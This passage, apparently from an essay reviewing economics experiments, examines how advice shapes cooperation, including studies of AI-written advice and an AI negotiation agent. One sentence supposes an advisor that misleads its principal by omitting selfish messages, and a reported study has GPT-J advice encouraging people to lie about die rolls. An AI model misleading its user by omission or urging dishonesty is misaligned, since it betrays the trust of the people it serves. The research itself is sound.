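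The same advice can therefore be bad in private and reasonable in public. If a player privately tells a selfish successor to contribute everything, the successor loses money by obeying. If the whole group hears the message, the successor may gain more from the others' contributions than their own contribution costs. The successor would still earn most by contributing nothing while the others obey, so the advice serves the group better than it serves any one selfish listener.

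In a game that is not a social dilemma, advice read aloud to the whole group can fully serve each player's own interests. In *Talking Ourselves to Efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) used a stag hunt with many players, in which each player's earnings depend on their own effort and on the lowest effort in the group. High effort is the best choice for a player who expects it from everyone else, but it is wasted if even one player has doubts and chooses low effort. Advice from earlier players led groups to the efficient outcome when it was common knowledge, but not reliably when players merely received it. A player who has read "choose the highest effort" still can't be sure that the others have read it too.

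Such advice can shape how people play long after the advisers have left. In *Social Learning & Coordination Conventions in Inter Generational Games*, Schotter and Sopher compare it to a retiring chief executive telling a successor what to expect from a rival firm. They find that word-of-mouth advice can be a strong force in creating social conventions.

A third party can also choose which advice players see. In *Breeding Cooperation* (2010), researchers selected cooperative messages that earlier players had left and showed them to later players. This increased cooperation at least as much as letting players talk during the game. But an advisor that hid the messages recommending selfishness would mislead its principal by omission, even if every message it passed on was sincere.

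### When people obey a shared advisor

Recommendations from a common source work differently, because following them can be in each player's own interest. Cason and Sharma tested this with a version of chicken in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria* (2007). They privately recommended a move to each player, choosing the recommendations so that each player would do best by following them if the others did too. Players were reluctant to follow some of the recommendations.

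The researchers then paired people with robots that always followed the advice, and people became willing to follow it too. They remained willing when another person received the robot's earnings, so the earlier reluctance probably didn't come from feelings about the other player's payoff. Players seem to have doubted that other people would follow the advice.

That doubt can be reasonable. In the chicken game used earlier, a player told to defect should do so only if the other player is more than 2/3 likely to follow the recommendation to restrain. An advisor's plan can therefore be good and still fail because its clients don't trust each other to follow it.

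In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) varied the quality of the recommendations, again in chicken. People followed advice only if it satisfied the obedience constraint and made them better off than the game's ordinary equilibria. They rejected a pattern of advice that would have paid very well if everyone had obeyed, because each player could gain by disobeying. They also rejected a pattern that was an equilibrium but would have left them worse off.

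Theory predicts the first rejection. The second is encouraging because, in theory, a shared advisor can trap its clients in a bad equilibrium, but these players didn't follow the advice.

### Selfish advice from AI

People may follow advice to be selfish more readily than advice to be good. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result, earning from £0.50 for reporting a one to £3 for reporting a six. Some first read advice encouraging either honesty or dishonesty, written by a person or by GPT-J, an early language model.

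In one experiment, advice to lie made people more dishonest, but advice to be honest didn't make them more honest. AI and human advice had similar effects, whether or not people were told which they were reading. Perhaps people use selfish advice as an excuse for something they were already tempted to do. If so, advice to defect could have more influence in a social dilemma than advice to cooperate. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because participants weren't playing against anyone else.

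Other people partly accept the excuse. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) offered 60 people a choice between keeping 100 points and keeping 60 while giving 40 to a charity. Some first read selfish or generous advice from a person or from GPT-4. Another 633 people then judged these choices and could spend up to 20 of their own points to punish the person who had chosen, who lost 3 points for each point spent.

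| Advice before a selfish choice | Average points spent on punishment | Average points lost by the selfish person |
|---|---|---|
| **Generous** | 6.1 | 18 |
| **None** | 5.4 | 16 |
| **Selfish** | 4.3 | 13 |

Whether the advice came from a person or from AI didn't affect punishment, although judges held people more responsible for a selfish choice if they had followed AI advice. Even after punishment, the selfish choice paid better in every case. The judges knew which option the advice recommended but didn't read the advice itself.

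This suggests that loyal advice could make a dilemma worse even if it tells the principal nothing new. If other players are more forgiving of someone who was "only following advice", they will punish defection less. That could make defecting more attractive in a group that relies on its members to enforce an agreement, as Ostrom's did.

### An AI that serves its own user

*Choose Your Agent*, the negotiation experiment mentioned earlier, comes closer to testing loyal advice. In 81 groups of three, people traded colored chips whose value to each player was private. Each group played one game with each of three kinds of AI help, all based on the same model: an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on the user's plans, and a delegate that moved on the user's behalf. Players could choose on every turn whether to use the AI.

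In an earlier study, groups without AI achieved 54 percent of the possible gains from trade. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, compared with 3 for the coach and less than 1 for the advisor. Only the delegate's effect was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The advisor's suggestions were good, but people often didn't use them. They asked for its help with only 55 percent of their offers and changed 29 percent of its suggestions before sending them. About half of those changes made the trade smaller. The AI also took about ten seconds to respond in a game with one-minute turns, which left people with an advisor or coach less time to think.

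Loyal help could benefit the whole group here because trades are voluntary, so an AI can get its user a better deal only by finding one that someone else also wants. This result may not carry over to a prisoner's dilemma, where a loyal advisor can help its user gain at the other player's expense without that player's consent.

### Whose interests did the advice serve?

The experiments in which players received separate advice differ in whom the advice was meant to help and in whether selfishness hurt another player. The success of advice that promotes the group's interests is not evidence that advice loyal to each player produces cooperation.

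| Study | Aim of the advice | Game |
|---|---|---|
| **Moir; Isaac, McCue and Plott** | To inform players of the best joint plan | Defecting pays |
| **Chaudhuri and colleagues (2006)** | Up to earlier players, who mostly urged contributing | Defecting is dominant |
| ***Breeding Cooperation*** | To help the group, through selected messages | Public goods game |
| **Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher** | Up to earlier players | Many-player stag hunt |
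| **Cason and Sharma; Duffy and Feltovich** | To coordinate both players | Chicken |
| **Leib and colleagues (2023)** | To promote honesty or lying, as assigned | No other player |
| **Leib and colleagues (2025)** | To promote selfishness or generosity, as assigned | One person and a charity |
| ***Choose Your Agent*** | To help the AI's own user | Voluntary trade |

None of these studies gave every player in a prisoner's dilemma an advisor loyal to that player alone. Such an experiment could compare two kinds of loyal AI advisor. One would assume its principal wanted as much money as possible, so it would always recommend defection. The other would first ask how its principal would feel about cheating a partner who cooperated, and then forecast what the partner would do. If people are like the players who talked freely in the experiment by He and colleagues, the second advisor would often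 recommend cooperation, and its principal would be glad to have followed that advice.
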